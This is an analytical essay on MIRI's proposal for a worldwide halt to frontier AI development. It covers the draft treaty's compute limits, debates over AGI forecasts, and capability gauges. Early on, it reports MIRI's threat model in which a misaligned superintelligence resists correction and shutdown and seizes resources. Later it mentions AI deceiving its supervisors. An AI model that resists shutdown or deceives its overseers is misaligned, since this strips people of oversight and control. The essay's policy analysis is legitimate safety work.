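# MIRI's case for halting AI whatever the arrival date of superintelligence

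## What does MIRI want to halt, and until when?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that works on the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built ASI, and MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from doing so, possibly for decades, by enforcing a worldwide halt to work that advances general AI capabilities. Existing AI would stay in use. MIRI wants the halt to begin now, even though it does not claim to know when ASI would otherwise arrive.

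### From research to campaigning

For most of its history, MIRI did research. By its own account, it has worked on the subject for more than two decades and helped found the field of alignment, which tries to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on, with communications serving the policy aim. A follow-up post said more bluntly that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems worldwide. In its view, nothing less would keep misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Technical alignment research became a lower priority than newer work on how governments could restrict AI and check that other governments were doing the same.

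Two years later, MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), describes an active campaign: an op-ed in The Hill urging the US government to lead a global halt, a series of debates and interviews, and a daily commentary channel called AI StopWatch. The channel's writers also cover jobs and privacy, hoping to reach readers who do not yet worry about extinction.

MIRI explains its reasons for a halt in *The Problem* (2024), its long statement of its position. It argues that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. An AI that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep steering towards an outcome and find ways round obstacles, as a chess program does, though it needs no desires or feelings to do so. Developers cannot reliably choose the outcome,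 because training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and good behaviour in training is compatible with many different internal goals. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that like junk food. A superintelligence aimed at the wrong outcome would resist correction and shutdown, since either would prevent that outcome, and it would take control of resources that people need. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but here they would get one attempt, on a system unlike any they had practised on. MIRI therefore expects anyone who builds ASI with present methods to cause human extinction.

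MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term. That figure is a judgement about an argument, and many people who take the danger seriously give much lower estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that many experts think the figure is around 10%. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The paper's four authors work for MIRI, but they base their argument on the 10% figure and call even that risk unacceptable. This is a sensible choice, because few governments will start from 90%. But a reader who starts from 10% will also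 examine the downsides of a halt more closely.

### The draft agreement

MIRI's proposal is a full treaty text, published in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries then join. At first, the two would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each would hold a veto. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and keep the technical rules up to date.

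The draft centres on compute limits, which are legal caps on the computation a developer may use to train a model. The limits are measured in FLOPs, and each FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval and no monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
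| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Training runs in the middle band need approval as well as monitoring. The developer must first hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total computation. On-site inspectors from both the US and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and the Technical Body can pause the run if the model begins to show worrying abilities.

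Enforcing any of this requires knowing where the chips are, so the draft allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites (the H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI). Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they carry out about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Breaking the compute limits with a cluster just under the chip limit would therefore take a long time. Owners of larger clusters would keep their chips. Big data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors inside, while smaller clusters might have to move into a monitored building that their owners would then use remotely.

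The limits are low compared with the compute used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. According to MIRI, developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. So the draft would forbid companies to repeat training runs they finished years ago, but it would not take away the resulting models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and since anyone can download many of them, no government could recall them. This is why the draft sets a separate, lower cap on further training, which would stop people from upgrading old models by much.

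MIRI's proposed limit on training compute, 10^24 operations, is below what has already been used to train models without catastrophe. The limit is a proxy for the dangerous threshold, the capability level past which humans could no longer stop or correct what AI does, which nobody can measure. MIRI would rather cap capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas anyone with access to the data centre can count operations. MIRI chose 10^24 because it expects models trained with that much compute to be safe with current algorithms, and because the figure leaves a margin for better ones. A government can revise the legal limit, but doing so doesn't change where the dangerous threshold lies.

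The margin shrinks if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 FLOP what now takes 10^24, and capabilities that now require training in the monitored range could be reached below it. Progress can also come in larger jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of average progress. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, including work on general-purpose training methods that would sharply raise capabilities or cut the computation needed, training spread across many scattered machines, and more efficient AI chips. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They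 hope to limit the damage outside AI, partly because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

Under the halt, people could still legally use today's chatbots and coding assistants, and anyone could train small models. Developers could build systems for a particular job, such as self-driving cars or medical diagnosis, and the Technical Body could license some of these even above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI admits that the halt would still have real drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI that would otherwise have been built.

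The draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This rule gives the treaty much of its force, because governments don't have to prove that a particular project would have been dangerous.

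### Why every country

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together but nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. These rough figures from 2025 measure how long a rival would need to reach the frontier at that time. Scher and colleagues do not know how far the frontier is from ASI. Still, it is hard to dispute that a company or country that stops by itself gives up the benefits of the technology and removes very little of the danger. Even a developer who fears ASI therefore has a reason to keep going.

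Countries outside the coalition would therefore lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a state or company tried to build ASI anyway, members could start with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, launch narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A worldwide halt needs some way to deal with countries that refuse, but the provision MIRI proposes for this is the one a government would find hardest to sign.

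### What changed between versions

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of the proposal, published on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It already had the rule of 16 chips, twice the number that the book had called clearly safe. It put an international agency in charge, under a council of fifteen states that decided most questions by majority vote. By November 2025, the proposal had replaced the agency with the two-country council and assigned most of the checking to the American and Chinese intelligence services. That looks like a concession to how the two powers behave, since neither would let a majority of other states decide whether its rival was cheating.

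The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues and the summary that MIRI published in May both keep the limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips. MIRI lists no revised draft among its later 2026 posts. Algorithms have improved for another year, so if Scher and colleagues' estimate of threefold annual progress holds, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP now permits noticeably more capable models than it did when they chose it. The proposed Technical Body would have the power to lower the ceiling.

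MIRI does not expect governments to sign all of this at once, and an appendix breaks the agreement into stages. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes an "Off Switch" as the step that leads to a halt. The Off Switch consists of the legal and technical systems that would let governments shut down frontier AI development.

### Until when

The draft sets no end date for the halt. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They say this might involve an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that then proceeds carefully. World leaders might add their own conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

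This test for resuming AI development is loose because it doesn't specify how many years of success would be enough or whose consensus would count. The voting rules matter more than the wording. The Executive Council can change the agreement's fundamentals only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by objecting. A review conference meets every three years. A country can withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to pursue ASI.

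MIRI expects the halt to be long, "potentially decades". It thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race but still prove too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. It calls the odds of aligning an ASI built within the next decade "extraordinarily low". On that view, alignment will take generations of researchers.

### Three claims in one

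MIRI says on its homepage that survival depends on delaying ASI "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". People tend to accept or reject this position as a whole, but it contains three claims, and one could be true without the others.

**Nobody should build superintelligence with today's understanding of AI.** This claim is about the current state of knowledge and doesn't depend on when anyone expects superintelligence to arrive, so a person who expects it in 2070 can agree.

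**A halt must come before AI crosses the dangerous threshold.** Past that level, by definition, people can no longer enforce one. How much time this leaves depends on the lead time, meaning the years between deciding to halt and having a halt that works. It also depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and on whether there is a warning shot, an AI incident alarming enough to change policy but small enough to survive.

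**The halt must start now.** MIRI has to show that waiting is dangerous, because someone could accept both of the other claims and still prefer to wait until 2030. The hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that AI crosses the dangerous threshold given that it has not done so yet, might already be too high. Or delay might make a later halt much harder to carry out. The draft treaty gives a simpler argument. In Article I, the parties give up all work that materially advances towards ASI "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". By this reasoning, not knowing the date is reason enough to stop today.

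## Why does MIRI decline to name a date, and what does it say instead?

MIRI does not name a date because it thinks nobody can know it. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls. Predicting that a technology is coming can be an easy call even when predicting the year is a very hard one, and they do not claim to be able to make hard calls.

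Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, and the first test took place six years later. The government would have found that timing very useful, but Szilard had no way of knowing it. The example shows that a person can understand a technology better than anyone alive and still be unable to predict when it will arrive. It isn't evidence of how often such warnings come true, since they picked a man who turned out to be right.

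Yudkowsky and Soares then argue, correctly, that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is a long way off. They accept that it is also different from knowing that it is close. In their view, people who call smarter-than-human AI imminent and people who call it incalculably distant are both claiming knowledge that nobody has. They still want humanity to react soon, because they see a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to act together. Their case for urgency therefore depends on the claim that better information won't arrive in time, as well as on uncertainty about the date.

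### Smoke without an alarm

That claim predates the book. In 2017, many AI researchers thought it was too early to work on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Yudkowsky (2017) replied in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they were waiting for a signal that would never come.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing. Students sitting alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people look at one another before they decide whether to worry. Visible smoke is a better reason to think a building is burning than a ringing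 alarm is. But when an alarm rings, each person knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected plenty of signs that AGI was coming, but none, short of AGI itself, that everyone would accept.

Yudkowsky did not expect experts to do much better than the public. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. (Another MIRI text, the book's supplement, gives the figure as a thousand years.) In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. These were the best-informed people in the world on their subjects. Anyone outside the leading project has to judge from older knowledge, and Yudkowsky thought most people judged by how hard the work felt with the tools they had, even though tools improve quickly. He asked how long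 it took for something at the limit of what the whole field could do with neural networks to become a week's work for one graduate student, and the most common answer was five years.

Yudkowsky also tested a conference panel that had just agreed AGI was far off. He asked its members for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them hesitantly named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months a system had reached about 70% on the schemas. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence was not based on a model of AI progress. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Grace and colleagues. Asked when machines could do every occupation, they gave a 50% chance within 121 years, but a subgroup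 asked when machines could do every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

A commenter on the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. At the start, the roller expects to need twenty rolls. After a hundred failures she still expects to need twenty more, because the chance of a 1 is 5% on every roll, whatever came before. If AI progress worked like this, "about twenty years" would be a reasonable forecast every year, including the year superintelligence arrived.

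Unlike a die, AI research accumulates knowledge and computing power, so its chance of success should change over time, and there may be evidence of the change. Yudkowsky would reply that nobody knows how many more breakthroughs AGI needs, so each new one leaves people about as uncertain as before. He sketched a scenario, with details he called made up, in which it became acceptable to say that AGI might be ten years away only very shortly before the end. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which looks back at forecasts from the early 2020s, puts the present range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Forecasts of ten years or less have been common since about 2023, so either AGI is very close or people became willing to talk this way sooner than Yudkowsky imagined.

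A bigger difference is that in 2017 Yudkowsky was asking people to start alignment research, while MIRI now uses the same uncertainty to argue for a worldwide halt. If AGI turned out to be sixty years away, starting research early would have used some researchers' time, but a halt would sacrifice far more. The argument may therefore justify early research without justifying a halt.

### Why Yudkowsky avoids giving odds on a year

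Forecasters who can't name a date normally give a probability for each year instead. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as a dialogue, Yudkowsky (2021) explains why he prefers not to give these probabilities.

Part of Yudkowsky's explanation is that AGI arrives when the available computing power reaches the amount needed to build it, and that amount falls as researchers learn more about building minds. Anyone can extend a graph of computing power, but nobody has a graph of the relevant knowledge, and almost nothing is known about how the requirement falls as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict a date, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

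The roboticist Hans Moravec made this mistake in 1988. He estimated the computing power of the human brain, worked out that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected strong AI around then. His hardware forecast was very good, since supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

Yudkowsky's other reasons are personal. He calls naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He fears that if he forced his intuitions into numbers, the numbers would be worse than the intuitions and he might start to rely on them. He also thinks that dwelling on timelines is bad for people's mental health. He has named specific years in the past. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI that would leave humans behind, and he once painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. The essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI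 Risk Estimates* criticizes some of his predictions about technological risks as dramatic and overconfident, though it openly describes its examples as cherry-picked.

Yudkowsky declines to state a probability, but he concedes that he acts like someone whose median, the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive, falls "well before 2050". He once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though "not totally seriously" according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. For planning, he advises people to assume that they will get at most two years of warning.

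He also answers a common objection, that someone so unsure should move towards the later dates that more cautious people give. He replies with an extreme case, a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now. This forecast is "less certain" in the mathematical sense, since it spreads probability thinly over a very long period. But it also implies something like 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which nobody would call modest. Putting more probability on late years takes it away from early ones, and that needs a reason too.

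This is a good reply, but it doesn't solve the main problem with his silence. Other people can score a forecaster who gives a probability for each year, but "well before 2050" would fit 2027 and 2042 about equally well, so it can hardly be proved wrong for a long time. If MIRI is asking governments for something as costly as a halt, governments can fairly ask for odds, even rough and intuitive ones.

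### How the 2021 attack has held up

In 2021, Yudkowsky criticized a report that Ajeya Cotra had written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy the year before. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimated when developers could afford it. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky dismissed the whole method. He noted that her median was thirty years away, and that people had been placing strong AI thirty years away for decades, an observation he attributes to Charles Platt.

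He was probably right that Cotra's date was too late. Astral Codex Ten now puts it about twenty years too late. That would be a large error even for a forecast with such wide margins, because her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate.

His explanation has held up less well. He expected a different way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but as Astral Codex Ten points out, no such shift has happened. He also suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, but the relation between scale and performance has mostly held. Most of Cotra's error came from one input. She and Tom Davidson, who revised her model in 2023, assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was closer to 200%. Along with some smaller errors,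 this led them to expect effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the measured values into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave a date of 2030.

So the method came closer to working than Yudkowsky allowed, but that is only modest reassurance for anyone planning by it. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least, and the date she gave now looks two decades too late. The 2030 date is also a forecast, and although it agrees with current opinion, nobody knows yet whether it is right.

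### The ranges MIRI does give

MIRI says more about timing in its official texts than Yudkowsky does. In a September briefing, MIRI (2024) called the timeline "uncertain, but probably not long". A later, undated version, *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, gives a range in years, as does *The Problem*, which MIRI reposted in 2025.

| Text | Early end | Late end |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI briefing, September 2024 | Uncomfortable ruling out the next year or two | Surprised if still several decades away |
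| *The Problem*, MIRI, 2025 | Uncomfortable ruling out the next year or two | Moderately surprised if still two decades away |
| Later version of the MIRI briefing | Not surprised by two or five years | Surprised if more than twenty years away |

The changes are small, but they aren't all in one direction. MIRI changed "uncertain" to "highly uncertain" in the later briefing and dropped "imminent" from the heading about extinction, but it also shortened the upper end of its range from several decades to twenty years. The two years after September 2024 have now passed without ASI. This hardly counts against MIRI, since someone can be uncomfortable ruling out an event and still think it unlikely. The undated version is harder to check because its range starts whenever someone reads it, so a reader in 2035 would still be two to twenty years away from the predicted arrival.

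These phrases can be turned into rough numbers. Suppose "surprised" means that MIRI gives ASI a 10% to 20% chance of taking more than twenty years, and suppose the chance of arrival, *h*, is the same every year. Then (1 − *h*)^20 lies between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes *h* about 8% to 11% a year. The median wait is six to nine years, and the chance of ASI within two years is 15% to 21%. Other readings of "surprised" would change these figures, and the yearly chance is unlikely to be constant. But the phrases are still a forecast. On this reading, MIRI gives ASI an 80% to 90% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, compared with the 10% someone would give if they knew only that it would arrive in the next two centuries and spread the probability evenly.

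Soares has gone further in interviews. He told Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, that he does not think there are decades left in which to negotiate. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, he said in an interview published on 21 October 2026 that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%. This is a second-hand account of his personal estimate rather than of MIRI's position. On MIRI's account the extinction would come from superintelligence, so Soares must also think it more likely than not that someone will build superintelligence by 2036. Spread evenly over ten years, a 50% chance comes to just under 7% a year, close to what the briefing implies. If his figure already allows for governments possibly acting in time, he must think superintelligence would arrive even sooner if they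 did not.

MIRI declines to name a date because it thinks the range of plausible dates is wide. It still puts most of the probability within twenty years and a good deal of it within five. Yudkowsky and Soares could defend the wide range with the examples of Szilard and the Wright brothers, but they would need evidence about AI to justify putting so much weight on the near term. A reader can accept everything they say about Szilard and still doubt that superintelligence is likely to arrive that soon.

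In his interview with Exame, Soares compared the situation to a bus heading for a cliff, where the passengers should stop the bus before they argue about the exact odds of surviving the fall. The advice is sensible when everyone can see the cliff, but the dispute over AI is partly about how far away the cliff is.

### Errors in both directions

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites several forecasts as evidence that AI keeps arriving early. In 2021, users of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. Their forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The New York Times made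 a similar mistake in 1903, when it suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew just over two months later.

In all these examples, the event came, or seemed to be coming, sooner than people had expected. The later Metaculus figures fit this pattern less clearly. Metaculus has separate questions about a "weakly general" system, which is a lower bar, and a "general" one. The supplement appears to refer to the second.

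| Date of forecast | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | 2049 |
| 2022 | | 2037 |
| 2023 | | 2033 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| July 2026 | September 2027 or August 2028 | November 2030 or October 2032 |

The last row has two values in each column because two records of Metaculus from late July 2026 differ, and it is unclear which is right.

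Forecasters have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic about when AI will meet the lower bar. In early 2020 they expected a weakly general system around 2051. They later brought this forward by about 25 years, to January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. By February 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had slipped to October 2027. January 2026 passed without the question being settled, and by June 2026 Metaculus forecasters had pushed the median back another eight months. Some of this delay may have little to do with AI progress, since the question isn't settled until someone tests the system and announces the result.

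The median for general AI has not slipped in the same way. It moved by sixteen years between 2021 and 2023, then by one to three years between 2023 and 2026. The expected wait fell from 28 years in 2021 to 15, then 10, then about 7, and was four to six years in July 2026. Forecasts for the twenty-sided die would not behave this way. Either the forecasters have learned something about how far off AGI is, or they have all been influenced by the same excitement, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. But Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the forecasts as "varying wildly" fits 2021 to 2023 much better than the period since.

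Other forecasters have moved in the opposite direction from the weakly general question. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland shifted his by a similar amount. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. They subtitled the post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In its next update, the project moved its dates slightly earlier again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

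Astral Codex Ten describes a range of current opinion on when AI will arrive that extends into the 2040s. Still later dates come mainly from people who think the present way of building AI will turn out to be a dead end. MIRI would be surprised if ASI took more than twenty years, but someone who doesn't expect even AGI until the late 2040s would not be.

These dates are for different milestones, which may not coincide with the dangerous threshold. But they show that informed people disagree by a decade or more and that forecasts have been both too early and too late. Errors in both directions support one part of MIRI's argument as well as a long run of forecasts that were all too late would. A government that planned to halt AI development five years before AGI could easily miss the right year, because it would need a forecast reliable to within about five years, and nobody has shown that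 they can make one.

The errors don't show that the date is near. If forecasts miss in both directions, forecasters should widen their range, and because the range can't start before today, it has much more room to widen on the late side. The February 2025 forecast for weakly general AI already extended further on that side. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before December 2025, 22 months before the median, and a quarter after March 2032, 53 months after it. A wider range leaves a real chance of AGI in the next few years, but also a real chance that a halt starting now would begin decades before it was needed.

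Yudkowsky rejects the defence that even a small chance of an early date is enough when the stakes are extinction. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he objects to people who try to help MIRI by saying "even if there's a tiny chance", and he denies ever having argued that way. MIRI therefore needs to show a substantial probability of superintelligence in the near term. Szilard's letter and a list of failed forecasts can't establish one, so the support has to come from evidence about AI itself. Here MIRI's figures are close to those of Metaculus, whose users in February 2025 expected about 42 months between the first weakly general system and the first superintelligent one. Their median date for the weakly general system was October 2027, which would put superintelligence in the spring of 2031.

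## Can anyone tell how close the dangerous threshold is?

A government that knew exactly where the dangerous threshold lies would hardly need to know when AI will reach it. Suppose today's best model scores 100 on some scale of capability, and people lose control of AI at 150. Governments could ban everything above 140, and the ban would work equally well whether developers reached that level in two years or twenty. Now suppose governments know that capability rises ten points a year, but the threshold could be anywhere between 110 and 200. They could predict next year's models perfectly and still not know whether to stop next year or in ten years.

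If the threshold's location is unknown, the danger comes from each increase in capability rather than from the passing of time. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten generations of models. The first generation then has a 10% chance of crossing it. If five generations pass safely, the sixth has a 20% chance, because only five remain. On these assumptions, each safe generation raises the chance that the next one will cross the threshold. The size of the increase depends on the starting belief. Someone who gives even odds that the threshold lies beyond all ten generations would put the sixth generation's chance at about 7%.

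### Why MIRI expects a hidden threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in the online supplement to their book, mainly on a page called *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They begin by comparing human and chimpanzee brains, which have the same main parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no extra module for engineering. The main difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, and at some point they became capable of language, science and eventually a Moon landing. Anyone inspecting the brains alone would have struggled to tell which increase was going to matter.

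The comparison shows that a smooth change in one thing can produce an enormous change in another. It is a less useful guide to AI, partly because it is a single case. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know what made the difference in humans. They suggest communication, abstract thought or several factors that all had to be good enough at once. They also admit that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since language models had some knowledge of both from the start.

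Size alone can't determine when AI becomes dangerous. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and an unofficial estimate that Yudkowsky and Soares cite gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase took about four years and equals five or six successive increases the size of the one from chimpanzee to human brains. The models became much more useful, but people kept control of them. The next increase could still be the dangerous one, but the brain comparison gives no reason to expect danger at that step rather than another.

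Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, also part of the supplement. They say AI engineers cannot predict a new system's specific capabilities before running it. Overall performance, however, is fairly predictable. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate how this score rises with training compute, and the estimate works out to about 15 points for every tenfold increase. A developer can therefore make a reasonable guess at a model's score before training it. But the developer can't tell from the score whether the model will be able to break into a well-defended computer network or deceive the people supervising it, and control could depend on abilities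 like these.

Yudkowsky and Soares's third reason is that AI might take over the job of improving AI, creating a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one. They think development has a decent chance of getting out of control once AI can automate all of AI research, and that this could happen quietly inside a company. This is the easiest of their three reasons to test, because people can model the feedback loop and, at least in principle, measure it.

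### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the feedback loop by comparing it to nuclear fission. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

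The total number of splits is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. At the critical point, *k* = 1, it has no limit. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a split to the total, while the slightly smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. A little more uranium pushes *k* past 1 without changing how the individual atoms behave.

The total stays small for most of the way and then surges, which would surprise someone who watched only that number. But by the same formula, one divided by the total equals 1 − *k*, which shrinks steadily to zero as *k* approaches 1. Anyone who can measure the total can plot this second number and extend the line to estimate where it will reach zero, as the physicists who built the first nuclear reactor did.

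### How Fermi's team saw it coming

By late 1942 Enrico Fermi, once a doubter himself, could predict, almost to the layer of bricks, when a chain reaction in uranium would start. His team was building a reactor in a squash court in Chicago by stacking graphite bricks, many of them containing lumps of uranium. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

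The readings come from Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the declassified version of his wartime report. A bigger pile produces a higher reading even if *k* stays the same, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. The result falls to zero at the critical point. The table's last column shows the forecast from a straight line through each pair of successive rows.

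| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity | Straight-line forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi estimated that the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer. The early straight-line forecasts are wrong by up to eight layers, but they all err on the safe side by placing the critical point too early, and they improve as the pile grows. On the evening the team added the last layer, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson took more measurements. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, they were certain that the pile would sustain a reaction once they withdrew the control rods. They locked the rods in place and waited for Fermi.

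The next day the team pulled the last rod out in stages. With every neutron absorber removed, *k* was about 1.0006 and the reaction doubled roughly once a minute. It grew this slowly because a small percentage of the neutrons are released late, and the delay made the pile easy to control by hand. Any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction.

Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, contains a detail that helps MIRI's case, even though the physicists knew where the threshold was before they reached it. Earlier experiments on smaller assemblies had given values of *k* that were too low, and the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. If the team had trusted those estimates and stopped measuring, they would have passed the critical point while still expecting to build another quarter of the pile. They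 were safe because they had a reliable measurement, knew from theory what it meant, and could add one layer at a time.

### What the AI gauges measure

Several measurements of AI look like candidates for the indium foil. The best known is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially for years, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the curve looks smooth. They point out that bacteria doubling every hour in a dish also follow a smooth curve, yet the colony takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the dish within hours.

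The time horizon has also reached the limit of what METR can reliably measure. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored "at least 16 hours", and companies have released stronger models since. METR could raise the limit by adding tasks that take people weeks. The bigger problem is that nobody knows what time horizon, or what score on Epoch's index, would put AI beyond human control, whereas Fermi knew that his number would reach zero at the critical point.

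Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which comes closer to measuring the feedback loop. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The obvious weakness is that Anthropic is measuring itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

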